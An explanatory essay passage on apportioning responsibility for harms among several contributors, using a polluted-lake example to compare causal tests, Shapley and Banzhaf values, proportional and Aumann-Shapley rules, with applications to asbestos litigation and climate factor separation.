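| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESS test | cause | cause | cause | none |
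| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Degree of responsibility, weighted by release | 1/4 | 2/5 | 3/4 | 1.4 |
| Degree of causation, counting whole releases | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1 |
| Degree of causation, counting single units | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Dividing the releases into interchangeable units makes the shares proportional to the releases, so they are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 wherever the threshold lies. When the threshold is 5 units, A's share rises from 0 to 1/6, because the count now includes groups such as A's unit with both of B's and two of C's three. If C's release was a single burst pipe, no such group could have occurred, and it is hard to see why it should count.

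Philosophers still disagree about whether causal contribution comes in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) list Braham and van Hees among those who claim that it does. But Braham and van Hees don't treat their causal shares as degrees of blame. For example, a junior officer might order the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whose order the soldiers would have followed instead, stays silent. Each has a causal share of 1/2, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution.

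### Smoking, asbestos and the limits of the data

All of these methods assume that you know what would have happened without each act, but nobody knows this for one worker's lung cancer. Luo and colleagues work out how much we can learn from population data about a patient who both smoked and breathed asbestos dust.

Luo and colleagues assume that there is no confounding, so the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same cancer risk if their exposures had been the same. They also assume that neither exposure protects anybody from cancer. The four lung cancer risks from 1986 fit this second assumption, because each exposure raises the risk, but they can't prove that it holds for every worker. Under these assumptions, a patient with both exposures must belong to one of five types. Luo and colleagues split the responsibility equally between the exposures that played an active part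 in that type.

| Type | The worker gets cancer | Share of patients with both exposures | Smoking / asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | only with both exposures | 66.7–78.9% | 50 / 50 |
| Smoking-only | if and only if they smoke | 6.2–18.4% | 100 / 0 |
| Asbestos-only | if and only if they breathe asbestos | 0–12.2% | 0 / 100 |
| Parallel | with either exposure | 0–12.2% | 50 / 50 |
| Doomed | in any case | 2.7% | 0 / 0 |

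The data give only ranges for most of the types, because different mixtures produce the same four risks. For example, replacing one smoking-only patient and one asbestos-only patient with one synergistic and one parallel patient changes none of the risks. It doesn't change smoking's total share either, because smoking is assigned 100 percent and 0 percent of the first two cases and 50 percent of each of the second two. The average shares therefore don't depend on the unknown mixture, and the data give exact values of 51.8 percent for smoking, 45.6 percent for asbestos, and 2.7 percent for the background.

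Luo and colleagues' share for each exposure lies halfway between its leave-one-out share and its add-one-in share, because it averages the exposure's effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second. Leaving out smoking lowers the risk from 4.51 to 0.67 percent, a reduction of 85 percent. Leaving out asbestos lowers it by 79 percent, so the two leave-one-out shares sum to 164 percent. The add-one-in shares are 18 percent for smoking and 12 percent for asbestos.

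An unequal split can still give an exact answer, provided that an exposure's shares in the synergistic and parallel types add up to the same figure as its shares in the smoking-only and asbestos-only types. Luo and colleagues try an unequal rule that meets this condition but assigns much more to the background, and it gives smoking a single figure, 32.6 percent. They also try a rule that puts more weight on asbestos at work, for cases where a negligent employer seems more blameworthy than a smoker. This rule doesn't meet the condition, so the mixture of types no longer cancels out, and smoking's share lies somewhere between 40.2 and 41.4 percent. A rule that puts more weight on smoking gives it 61.2 to 62.4 percent. Not knowing the mixture of types leaves smoking's share uncertain by about one percentage point, while the choice of rule can change it by up to thirty. Luo and colleagues leave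 that choice to specialists in the field concerned.

Courts have often used a cruder test, the doubling-of-risk rule, which attributes a disease to an exposure if the exposure more than doubles the risk. The reasoning is that more than half of the exposed patients would have stayed healthy without the exposure, so it probably made the difference for any one patient. The rule needs only the risks with and without the exposure, and its result is all or nothing.

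The doubling rule works poorly when there are two strong causes. Among workers exposed to asbestos, smoking multiplies the risk of cancer by 6.7, and among smokers, asbestos multiplies it by 4.7. Both more than double the risk, and the rule gives no way to divide responsibility for the cancer between them. The rule also ignores smaller effects. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and a cold costs the neighbour 300 dollars. If the neighbour catches a cold, the chance that the spraying made the difference is one in three, which suggests damages of 100 dollars. But the risk rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so under the doubling rule the farmer would owe nothing.

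In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court did not require the workplace exposure to have doubled the risk of harm. Asbestos at work had multiplied the worker's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, by only about 1.18 compared with the asbestos in the general environment, which implies a chance of about 15 percent that the workplace made the difference. The court held the employer fully liable because the workplace exposure had materially increased the risk. To divide responsibility in such a case, Luo and colleagues' formula would also need the risk for people with only the workplace exposure and the risk for people with neither exposure. The two figures would be hard to obtain, because almost everyone breathes some asbestos from the general environment. Their method also handles only two causes, each either present or absent. The number of types grows quickly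 with three or more causes, and they describe extending the method to such cases as an open problem.

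## The Shapley value: averaging over every order

Leave-one-out measures the harm an act adds after all the others, and add-one-in measures the harm it adds before any of them. The Shapley value also accounts for every position in between. To calculate it, you list every order in which the acts could join one at a time, note how much the harm grows when each act joins, and average each act's figures over all the orders.

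The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in a 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009). He wanted to know what taking part in a game is worth to a player. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". When the rule is used to divide a harm, the players are the contributing acts, and an act's marginal worth is the harm it adds.

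### All six orders at the lake

Three emitters can join in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. In the low-threshold case, where 3 units kill all 36 tonnes of fish, the first emitter to bring the total to 3 or more adds the whole loss. The table gives the tonnes that each emitter adds.

| Order | Total release after each step | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 3, 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
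| B, A, C | 2, 3, 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| C, A, B | 3, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| C, B, A | 3, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Average | | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Each row sums to 36, so the averages do too. A adds nothing when it comes first or last, so both add-one-in and leave-one-out give it 0. Its 6 tonnes come entirely from the order in which it joins second, after B. B released twice as much as A but gets the same share, because 1 unit and 2 units have the same effect in this harm function. Neither kills the fish alone, but together they do.

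In the smooth case, where the harm is the square of the release, A adds 1, 1, 5, 11, 7 and 11 tonnes in the six orders, an average of 6. B's average is 12 and C's is 18. In the threshold case, where the fish die at 5 units, the loss appears only once both B and C have joined. Each joins after the other in half of the orders, so B and C have shares of 18 each and A's share is 0.

The shares in the smooth case are proportional to the releases because the harm is the square of the total release. If the harm were the cube of the total release, it would be 216 tonnes. Proportional shares would then be 36, 72 and 108 tonnes, but the Shapley values would be 40, 74 and 102.

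Two acts have only two possible orders, so the Shapley value lies halfway between add-one-in and leave-one-out. The shares that Luo and colleagues calculated, 51.8 percent for smoking and 45.6 percent for asbestos, are therefore Shapley values, as are the scores of 0.64 and 0.24 that Mu and Najib gave the two cars at the snowy junction.

### The formula and its weights

Listing orders soon becomes impractical. Ten acts have 3,628,800 orders, but only 1,024 sets. An act adds the same amount of harm whenever the same acts have joined before it, whatever order they came in, so you can group the orders by the set S of acts that came earlier. The Shapley value of act i is the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of

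[s! × (n − 1 − s)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

n is the number of acts, s is the number of acts in S, and s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s, with 0! equal to 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the acts in S come before i, since s! (n − 1 − s)! of the n! orders arrange the acts in S before i and the remaining acts after it. The second bracket is the harm that i adds when it joins S.

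With three acts, the weight is 1/3 when an act comes first, 1/6 when it joins either one of the other two alone, and 1/3 when it joins both. Each position in the order therefore has a total weight of 1/3. For C in the low-threshold case, the formula gives 36/3 + 36/6 + 36/6 + 0 = 24, as in the table.

### Four conditions that leave one rule

The three emitters never joined a queue, so an average over queues may look like an arbitrary choice. The usual defence doesn't mention orders at all. It starts from conditions, or axioms, that any fair division should meet. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the four standard ones, which for harms amount to the following:

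- Full division: the shares add up to the whole harm.
- Symmetry: two acts have equal shares if they add the same harm to every set of the other acts.
- Null player: an act that adds nothing to any set has a share of 0.
- Additivity: if a harm is the sum of two harms, such as lost fish and lost tourism in dollars, an act's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the two.

Shapley himself used three axioms because he combined full division and the null player condition into one, as the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows.

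Only one rule meets all four conditions. The proof begins by splitting any harm function into pieces, one for each set R of acts. The piece for R is a fixed amount of harm if all the acts in R take place, and 0 otherwise. For a single act, that amount is the harm it causes alone. For a pair, it is the harm the two acts cause together minus the amounts for each act. For three acts, it is the harm they cause together minus the amounts for each single act and each pair among them, and so on for larger sets. Every piece for two or more acts is an interaction term.

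Within one piece, acts outside R add nothing, so by the null player condition they get 0. The acts in R all have the same effect, so by symmetry their shares are equal, and by full division those shares add up to the piece. If R has three acts, each gets a third. By additivity, an act's share of the whole harm is the sum of its shares of the pieces. The four conditions therefore fix every share, so at most one rule can meet them. The average over orders meets all four, so it is the only rule that does.

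### Splitting each interaction term equally

The proof gives a second way to calculate the Shapley value. An act's share is all the harm it would cause alone, plus half of each interaction term for a pair that includes it, a third of each term for a trio that includes it, and so on. Game theorists call these solo harms and interaction terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi.

In the low-threshold case, C alone has a piece of 36 tonnes, and A and B alone have 0 each. The pair A and B has a piece of 36, because they kill everything together but nothing separately. The other two pairs have 0, because adding A or B to C kills nothing more. These pieces add up to 72, but the lake lost only 36 tonnes, so the piece for all three is −36.

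| Piece | Tonnes | A's part | B's part | C's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| A and B | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| A, B and C | −36 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Share | 36 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

These shares match those in the table of six orders. The negative piece corrects for overdetermination. C alone was enough to kill the fish, and so were A and B together, and without the negative piece the same deaths would be counted twice.

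Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, proves that the two calculations always agree. As acts are added in some order, the piece for R appears when the last act in R is added, and that act is assigned the whole piece. In a random order, every act in R is equally likely to be the last of R's acts to be added. If R has three acts, each is assigned the piece in a third of the orders, so its average share is a third of the piece.

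The second calculation also applies to the air pollution example of Clappier and colleagues. Homes and factories each produce 100 units of particles on their own, and ammonia from farms produces another 50 with the gas from each. Farms get 25 from each reaction, or 50 in all, and homes and factories get 125 each.

### The same rule in climate models

Climate modellers have a similar problem when they ask why the climate changed. About 3 million years ago, in the Pliocene, the oceans were some 2.5 to 3.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. There was more carbon dioxide in the air, the ice sheets were smaller and the vegetation was different. In a method called factor separation, modellers run simulations with each factor at either its Pliocene or its pre-industrial value, then try to divide the warming among the factors.

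Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, compared the existing ways to do this. If you change the factors one after another, the result depends on the order you chose. Stein and Alpert's 1993 method calculates the interaction terms but leaves them unassigned, and its results depend on whether you start from the Pliocene or the pre-industrial climate. Lunt and colleagues wanted the factors' contributions to add up to the total and not depend on a chosen order. They also wanted the explanation of why the Pliocene was warmer to match the explanation of why the pre-industrial climate was colder, with only the signs reversed.

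Lunt and colleagues proposed three methods that do this. The linear-sum method treats the simulations as the corners of a cube, with each edge changing one factor, and averages over every path from the pre-industrial corner to the Pliocene corner. With three factors there are six paths. Each edge that touches the starting or finishing corner lies on two paths and every other edge lies on one, which gives the weights of 1/3 and 1/6. The shared-interaction method splits each of Stein and Alpert's interaction terms equally among the factors that produce it. The scaled-residual method starts from a simpler average and corrects it so that the contributions add up to the total. Lunt and colleagues showed that the linear-sum and shared-interaction methods agree for up to four factors, and conjectured that they agree for any number.

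Jansma proved the conjecture in September 2026 by recognising that both methods are the Shapley value. Each path along the cube is an order in which factors join, and the interactions being shared out are Harsanyi dividends. Game theorists had long known that these two forms of the value are equal, but as far as Jansma knows, nobody had explicitly connected this to factor separation. Climate modellers can now use game theorists' sampling methods when there are too many combinations of factors to run.

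Jansma also applied the value to 14 factors in a simple climate model under a high-emissions scenario, dividing among them the overshoot of 2°C by 2100. The overshoot was 141.3 degree-years, where one degree-year is a year spent 1°C above the limit. The factors acting alone accounted for 108.9 degree-years, and interactions between them accounted for the remaining 23 percent. Carbon dioxide's share was 126.8 and methane's was 17.5. Together these exceed the total because the other twelve factors had a combined share of about −3. A negative share means that a factor reduced the harm.

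### The Banzhaf value

The weights in the Shapley formula depend on the size of the set that an act joins. Giving every set the same weight (1/4 with three acts) produces the Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 to measure power in voting. It is the harm an act would add on average if a separate coin toss decided whether each of the other acts took place. For the Shapley value, you would instead pick the number of earlier acts at random, with every number equally likely, and then pick that many of the other acts at random.

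| Harm function | Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Shapley | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Smooth | Banzhaf | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Threshold | Shapley | 0 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Threshold | Banzhaf | 0 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Low threshold | Shapley | 6 | 6 | 24 | 36 |
| Low threshold | Banzhaf | 9 | 9 | 27 | 45 |

The Banzhaf value meets every condition except full division. Like the Shapley value, it gives each act half of a pair's interaction term, but it gives each act only a quarter of a trio's, so a quarter of that term is left unassigned. In the smooth and threshold cases, no term involves all three emitters, and the two rules give the same shares. In the low-threshold case, the Banzhaf value subtracts only 27 of the 36 tonnes it should, so the shares add up to 9 tonnes too many.

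Some climate modellers ran into this problem. A 2012 method by Lunt and others estimated each factor's contribution by comparing all the pairs of simulations that differ only in that factor and averaging the differences with equal weights, which is the Banzhaf formula. Lunt and colleagues showed in 2021 that these contributions fail to add up to the total once there are three factors. The practical effect can be small. When they recalculated an earlier study of Pliocene warming at 55,296 points on the globe, each factor's global average changed by less than 10 percent, because the interactions were weak. The discrepancy was greatest in the North Atlantic, probably because all three factors affect the edge of the sea ice there.

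Their scaled-residual method corrects the equal-weight average by dividing the discrepancy in proportion to each factor's figure. At the lake, this reduces 9, 9 and 27 tonnes to 7.2, 7.2 and 21.6. Braham and van Hees's degree of causation gives the same shares. It counts the sets to which an act is necessary, and when the harm is all or nothing, an act's Banzhaf value is that count multiplied by a fixed amount. Its shares are therefore Banzhaf values rescaled to sum to the whole.

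### Is additivity fair?

Additivity is the hardest of the four conditions to defend as fair. Suppose the same releases kill the fish and make swimmers ill. If C has to pay for most of the fish, a judge might want to lower its share of the medical bills so that no emitter carries too much of the combined loss. Additivity rules this out because it requires a judge to divide each harm without considering the other. Hart notes that you can state the condition in terms of chance. If one of two equally likely harms will occur, an act's share beforehand is the average of its shares of the two. That makes sense for an emitter who cares only about the average payment. But people sometimes prefer to pay more in one case to pay less in another, and it isn't clear why a fair rule should ignore that.

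One reply is that you can derive the Shapley value without assuming additivity. The game theorist H. P. Young published the argument in 1985, following his 1982 working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*. He kept full division and symmetry, and replaced additivity and the null player condition with strong monotonicity, which says that if an act adds at least as much harm to every set in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. It follows that if an act adds exactly the same amounts in both situations, its share must be the same.

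The rescaled Banzhaf value breaks this condition. Suppose that in the low-threshold case C also destroys 36 tonnes of shellfish by dredging, which has nothing to do with A or B. Total harm is now 72 tonnes, and the Banzhaf values are 9, 9 and 63, which sum to 81. Rescaling them to sum to 72 raises A's share from 7.2 tonnes to 8 because of C's dredging. A's Shapley value stays at 6 tonnes, and C's rises by the full 36.

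Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets his three conditions. He first shows that an act that adds nothing gets a share of 0, which is the null player condition. If there is no harm, every share is 0 by symmetry and full division. An act that adds nothing adds the same amount as it would in that case, so its share is also 0. The rest of the proof removes interaction terms from the harm function one at a time. Removing a term doesn't change what acts outside it add, so their shares stay the same and follow from the simpler function. Acts that belong to every remaining term are interchangeable, so they split whatever is left equally.

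The 1982 paper proves the theorem for superadditive functions, in which two separate groups of acts together do at least as much harm as the sum of what each does alone. The low-threshold function isn't superadditive, since C alone kills 36 tonnes, A and B together kill 36, and all three together kill only 36. Hart states Young's 1985 result for harm functions in general, so it covers overdetermined harms.

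*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* uses Young's conditions to divide blame. In one of its examples, 100 fishermen all overfish, though 10 doing so would be enough to make the fish die out. Each expected the others to overfish anyway, so on an individual measure each has almost no blame, though the group plainly has some. The paper first assigns blame to every possible group, based on how much the group could have lowered the risk and how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then applies the Shapley value. If the fishermen are alike in these respects, each gets a hundredth of the blame of the whole group.

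Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell found another route, which needs no comparison between different harms. They give every set of acts a single number, its potential, starting with 0 for the empty set. The only requirement is that the leave-one-out contributions to each set's potential add up to that set's harm. In the low-threshold case, the potential is 0 for A, 0 for B and 36 for C. For A and B together, it must exceed A's potential and B's potential by amounts that sum to 36, so it is 18. It is 36 for A and C, 36 for B and C, and 42 for all three.

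Removing emitter A or B alone lowers the potential from 42 to 36, and removing C alone lowers it from 42 to 18. The drops for A, B and C are 6, 6 and 24, which are their Shapley values. Leave-one-out failed at the lake because it compared harms, but the same subtraction works when applied to the potential. The calculation uses only the eight values of the lake's harm function.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, reached a similar result for the original axioms. Those axioms determine the Shapley value of a harm even if you apply them only to functions built by adding and subtracting that harm's own subgames (the same harm with some of the acts left out). You can therefore use additivity within the lake without accepting it for fish and medical bills.

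These results narrow the dispute, because anyone who rejects additivity between unrelated harms also has to reject full division, symmetry or strong monotonicity for them. The judge who wants to lighten C's medical bills would be rejecting strong monotonicity, because C's share would depend on the fish as well as on what C added to the illness. The fish may be a good reason to change what C pays, but it is hard to see why they would change how much of the illness C caused.

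### Equal splits and the list of acts

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* concludes that the philosopher Cooper would probably reject full division. Cooper denied that a group's responsibility always divides among its members. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a particular fraction of it. An analyst using factor separation can respect this view by reporting the interaction terms separately, as Lunt and colleagues recommend when the interactions are themselves of interest. For the smooth lake, the report would give 1, 4 and 9 tonnes for the emitters alone and 22 tonnes for their interactions. This would be accurate, but no emitter would have to pay the fishermen for the 22 tonnes.

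There is more than one way to divide those 22 tonnes. The largest term in the smooth case is the 12 tonnes that B and C cause together. The Shapley value gives each of them 6. Splitting the term by release would give B 4.8 and C 7.2, and a court might prefer to put most of it on whichever emitter broke the law. The argument for an equal split is that both emitters are necessary for the 12 tonnes, and nothing else in the harm function favours either of them for that term. Any unequal split relies on facts from outside the function, such as tonnes released, knowledge or negligence. I think an equal split is a sensible default when those facts are missing or irrelevant, but it isn't a finding about what caused the harm. Weighted Shapley values, which replace the equal split with fixed unequal proportions, still give full division.

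The equal split also makes the shares depend on how you list the acts. If you count C's release in the low-threshold case as three acts of 1 unit each, A's share falls from 6 tonnes to 5.4, B's rises from 6 to 14.4, and C's total falls from 24 to 16.2, although the lake and the fish are the same. C's share falls because none of its acts is now enough to kill the fish alone, and B's rises because it is now the largest single act on the list.

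Adding a supplier has a different effect. In the smooth case, suppose you also list D, who sells C the chemical that C releases. C and D have equal shares, because neither does any harm without the other. A's interaction with C now needs three acts instead of two, so A gets a third of it instead of half. The shares become 5 tonnes for A, 10 for B, and 10.5 each for C and D. Together, C and D get 21 tonnes, up from 18 for C alone, because they are listed separately.

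The axioms don't determine which list is right. If the releases are continuous flows with no natural units, you can divide them into smaller and smaller pieces, which leads to the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that vary smoothly.

### Combinations that could never occur

Calculating the Shapley value requires an amount of harm for every set of acts, including sets that could not have occurred. Some of these amounts are easy to fill in. If D's chemical stays in the warehouse because C doesn't exist, no fish die, so the harm is 0. Jansma's climate example is harder. Its 14 factors include methane and the water vapour that forms in the stratosphere when methane breaks down. Half of the 16,384 simulations keep methane at its 1750 level, and half of those still include the extra vapour, which could not be there without the extra methane.

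A model can calculate the warming in such a world, so the Shapley values can be computed. But they give the vapour its own share, which is left out of methane's 17.5 degree-years, although the vapour exists only because of the methane. Bills to methane emitters based on methane's share would therefore be too low. Averaging only over orders in which methane comes before the vapour doesn't solve this, because the vapour would still be credited with the warming it adds when it joins. It is better to treat the two as one factor, which also removes the impossible combinations.

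This works when one item on the list is a consequence of another. When the acts are separate but nobody can say what one would have done without the rest, there may be no sensible number to enter. Shapley acknowledged this dependence in *A value for n-person games*, where he listed among his inherited assumptions that the function giving each group's worth represents the game adequately. If the values for some sets are guesses, the shares are partly guesses too, and the formula gives some of those guesses large weights. With three acts, two thirds of the weight in an act's share falls on the harm it adds when it comes first and when it comes last. The harm a single act would do alone is often the hardest value to find, since a harm that takes many acts to produce rarely occurs with only one.

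## Proportional shares and harms made of very many small acts

A proportional share is an act's fraction of some measured total, multiplied by the whole harm. Calculating it takes only the size of each act and the total harm, so you don't have to guess the harm from combinations of acts that never occurred. The lake received 6 units and lost 36 tonnes of fish, so each unit accounts for 6 tonnes, and the shares are 6 tonnes for A, 12 for B and 18 for C. The shares are the same in the smooth, threshold and low-threshold cases because the calculation doesn't use the harm function. Some courts have used such a rule, dividing liability by each firm's share of the market.

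Proportional shares need no defence if the harm is additive, and climate damages are nearly additive over the range of a single producer's emissions. If the harm is not additive, the proportional rule has to be justified. Of the three harm functions for the lake, only the smooth one has Shapley values that match the proportional shares.

### Moving quantities between actors

One argument for proportional shares is that a group of actors can't lower its combined share by rearranging releases among its members. Suppose the fish die at 5 units and each emitter releases 2. All three are necessary, so each has a Shapley share of 12 tonnes. If A then transfers 1 unit of its release to C, the releases become 1, 2 and 3, and the Shapley shares become 0, 18 and 18. A and C have cut their combined share from 24 tonnes to 18. B's share has risen from 12 to 18, although B still releases 2 units and the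 lake still contains 6. Under the proportional rule, A and C's combined share is 24 tonnes both before and after the transfer.

Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, look for every rule under which no group can change its combined share by moving quantities among its members. Of these, only the proportional rule also divides the full amount, gives nothing to an actor with a quantity of zero and never gives a negative share.

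The proof is short when one number describes each actor. Hold the total release and the total harm fixed. When the other actors move quantities among themselves, their combined share stays the same, so an actor's share can depend only on its own quantity. If an actor with quantity x transfers all of it to another with quantity y, the pair's combined share can't change, and the first actor's share becomes zero. So the shares for x and y must add up to the share for x + y. A nonnegative share that adds up in this way must be a constant multiplied by the quantity, and full division fixes the constant at the total harm divided by the total quantity. The argument needs at least three actors, because with only two, their combined share is always the whole harm.

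The drawback of the proportional rule is that it treats all units alike even when their effects differ. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, describe a conflict between the principle that people should not pay for costs they don't cause and the principle that equal demands should be charged equally. Post offices follow the second when they charge the same for rural and urban letters, though the costs differ. If A's unit turned out to be harmless, the rule would still assign it 6 tonnes, which breaks the null player condition.

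### Scaling all the acts up together

The Aumann-Shapley value, which the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, allows for such differences. It is calculated as if all the emitters started from zero and increased their releases together, always in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3, until they reached the actual amounts. Each emitter's share is the total damage that its own increases do along the way.

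Let x_i be the amount emitter i releases, and let D be the harm as a function of all the amounts. When the releases have reached a fraction t of their final size, emitter i is releasing t·x_i. A small further step dt adds x_i·dt units from emitter i. Each of these units does extra harm at the rate D_i, the slope of D when only i's amount increases. Adding up the steps from t = 0 to t = 1 gives emitter i's share:

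x_i × ∫₀¹ D_i(t·x) dt

The shares add up to the whole harm, because at every step the emitters' contributions together make up the whole increase in D.

If the harm depends only on the total release X, the slope is the same for every emitter. It is D′(tX), the rate at which harm rises when the total is tX. The integral of D′(tX) from t = 0 to t = 1 is D(X)/X, the average harm per unit, so emitter i's share is x_i × D(X)/X, the proportional share. In the smooth case, the slope is twice the total, so it rises from 0 to 12 and averages 6 tonnes per unit. The shares are therefore 6, 12 and 18 tonnes.

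When the harm was the cube of the total, the Shapley values were not quite proportional. They differ from the Aumann-Shapley shares because the Shapley value adds each emitter's whole release all at once. For amounts that can vary, *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) calls this the Shapley-Shubik rule and describes it as an average over paths along the edges of a box, while the Aumann-Shapley rule follows the diagonal.

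The path can start at a point other than zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for explaining the outputs of machine learning models, gives the formula with an arbitrary reference point, so the first factor becomes the difference between the actual amount and the reference amount. If the reference amount is the 1 unit that each emitter's permit allows, 27 tonnes of the smooth lake's loss remain to be divided. A has no excess, B has 1 unit and C has 2, so their shares are 0, 9 and 18 tonnes, in proportion to their excess releases.

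### Why many small acts lead to the same formula

The Aumann-Shapley value is what the average over queues becomes when every act is small. If thousands of emitters join in a random order, the group that arrives before you has almost exactly the same mix of emitters as the whole crowd, and it is equally likely to be any fraction of the crowd's size. Neyman's *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (2001) shows that if the harm function has a continuous slope, the Shapley values approach the diagonal formula as the largest act shrinks towards zero.

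The threshold harm function has no such slope, because the harm jumps at 5 units, but scaling up still works. The jump comes when every emitter has reached five sixths of its release, and A supplies a sixth of the small increase that triggers it, B a third and C half. The shares are again 6, 12 and 18. For all-or-nothing harms too, Neyman states that each act's Shapley share approaches its part of the total, provided that the largest act is small compared with the threshold's distance from both zero and the full total. This condition is needed because if the harm requires the entire release, every act is equally necessary, whatever its size.

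The Shapley and proportional shares can differ even when most of the acts are small. Suppose C's 3 units are a single act and the other 3 units come from thousands of households. When C joins the queue, the households ahead of it have released between 0 and 3 units, with every amount equally likely. If the threshold is 5, C triggers the loss only if they have released at least 2. The chance of that is one in three, so C's Shapley share is 12 tonnes. If the threshold is 4, C's share is 24 tonnes. If it is 3, C's share is all 36, and the households have none. The proportional rule gives C 18 tonnes in all three cases.

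### One release or several

How the acts are listed can therefore change the Shapley shares as much as the facts do. The table gives the shares in tonnes for four ways of listing the same 6 units in the threshold case.

| Acts on the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole releases | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| B's release as two acts, the others whole | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| C's release as three acts, the others whole | 5.4 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
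| Six separate units | 6 | 12 | 18 |

In the last row, the six units are interchangeable, so each has a share of 6 tonnes. In the second row, C is still necessary and any two of the other three units complete the harm, so C's share is half the loss and the other three have 6 tonnes each.

This gives actors a reason to rearrange their acts on paper. If B registers its factory as two companies, its share falls from 18 tonnes to 12, and A's share rises by 6. In other cases, actors can reduce their share by merging. If the fish died only at 6 units, all three emitters would be necessary and each would be responsible for 12 tonnes. If A and B then merged, their combined share would fall from 24 tonnes to 18, and C's would rise from 12 to 18.

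When acts reinforce each other, either merging or splitting players can raise their combined Shapley share. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal 2005) gives two examples. In one, merging two of four identical players raises their combined share from 4.5 to about 4.67. In the other, three identical players produce 6 together, and merging two of them lowers their combined share from 4 to 3.5. Knudsen and Østerdal also prove that no rule based only on the harm function can prevent both kinds of gain while ignoring the players' names. Their proof merges and splits the players of one example until the same two players must have a combined share of both 4 and 4.5. The result doesn't apply to the proportional rule, because that rule also uses the quantities.

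Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, add that checking whether an actor can lower its own share isn't enough, since other actors may pay it to split. In the low-threshold lake, for example, if B splits its release in two, B's share stays at 6 tonnes, but A's falls from 6 to 3 and C's rises from 24 to 27. A could therefore offer B money to split. Bahel and Trudeau conclude that where side payments are possible, splitting or merging must leave everyone's share unchanged.

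The Aumann-Shapley value meets this requirement when only the combined amount of the split acts affects the harm. For goods that come in whole units, Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, shows that it is the only rule that satisfies additivity and the null player condition and under which no one gains by splitting or merging demands. It treats each unit as a separate player, so how a company divides its units on paper does not affect its total share.

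This solves the problem of manipulation, but it doesn't show that a unit is the right thing to count. Counting single units makes sense if C chose each day whether to release another, but not if all its units escaped through one burst pipe.

Leaving small acts off the list also distorts the shares. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann-Shapley value to divide the "heat" of a topic, a score that combines average follower numbers, posts and replies, among 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. For one technology topic, the tenth of users with the most followers had 24 percent of the total. In panels of 100 drawn from the most visible users, the same group had 48 percent. Much of that gap comes from choosing visible people. Random panels of 100 didn't inflate the group's share, but they gave too little to the top 1 percent. Multiplying a panel's figures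 by one common factor would correct them if the score were additive, but this isn't guaranteed to work for other scores.

### The Owen value

Sometimes the acts do come in groups, such as all the loan decisions that one bank hands to an AI system. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, takes account of both the groups and the individual acts. As Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it, the groups first divide the total by the Shapley value, as if each were a single player, and the members of each group then divide its share, again by the Shapley value. Averaging only over the queues in which each group's acts are next to each other gives the same result.

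If the six one-unit acts in the threshold case are grouped by emitter, the shares of A, B and C are 0, 18 and 18 tonnes. The acts within a group are alike, so they split its share equally. A's unit gets 0, B's two units get 9 each and C's three get 6 each. C can't change its share by splitting its release further, because the new acts stay in its group. The drawback is that identical units of pollutant get different shares depending on who released them.

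When the acts in a group differ, how the group's share is divided among them depends on what each could do in combination with acts outside the group. Suppose one company takes over both A and C in the low-threshold case. A and C must then be next to each other in the queue, which leaves four possible queues: A, C, B; C, A, B; B, A, C; and B, C, A. A triggers the loss only in the third, so its share is 9 tonnes and C's is 27. The deal between the other two firms reduces B's share from 6 tonnes to zero, because B's release is harmless alone and the company's releases would have killed the fish without it.

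Groups also count equally, however many acts they contain. If the harm required all 6 units, each group would be assigned 12 tonnes, or 12 for A's one unit but 4 for each of C's three. A weighted version gives each group a weight equal to its number of acts, and in this case it produces the proportional shares of 6, 12 and 18 tonnes.

### When a proportional share misleads

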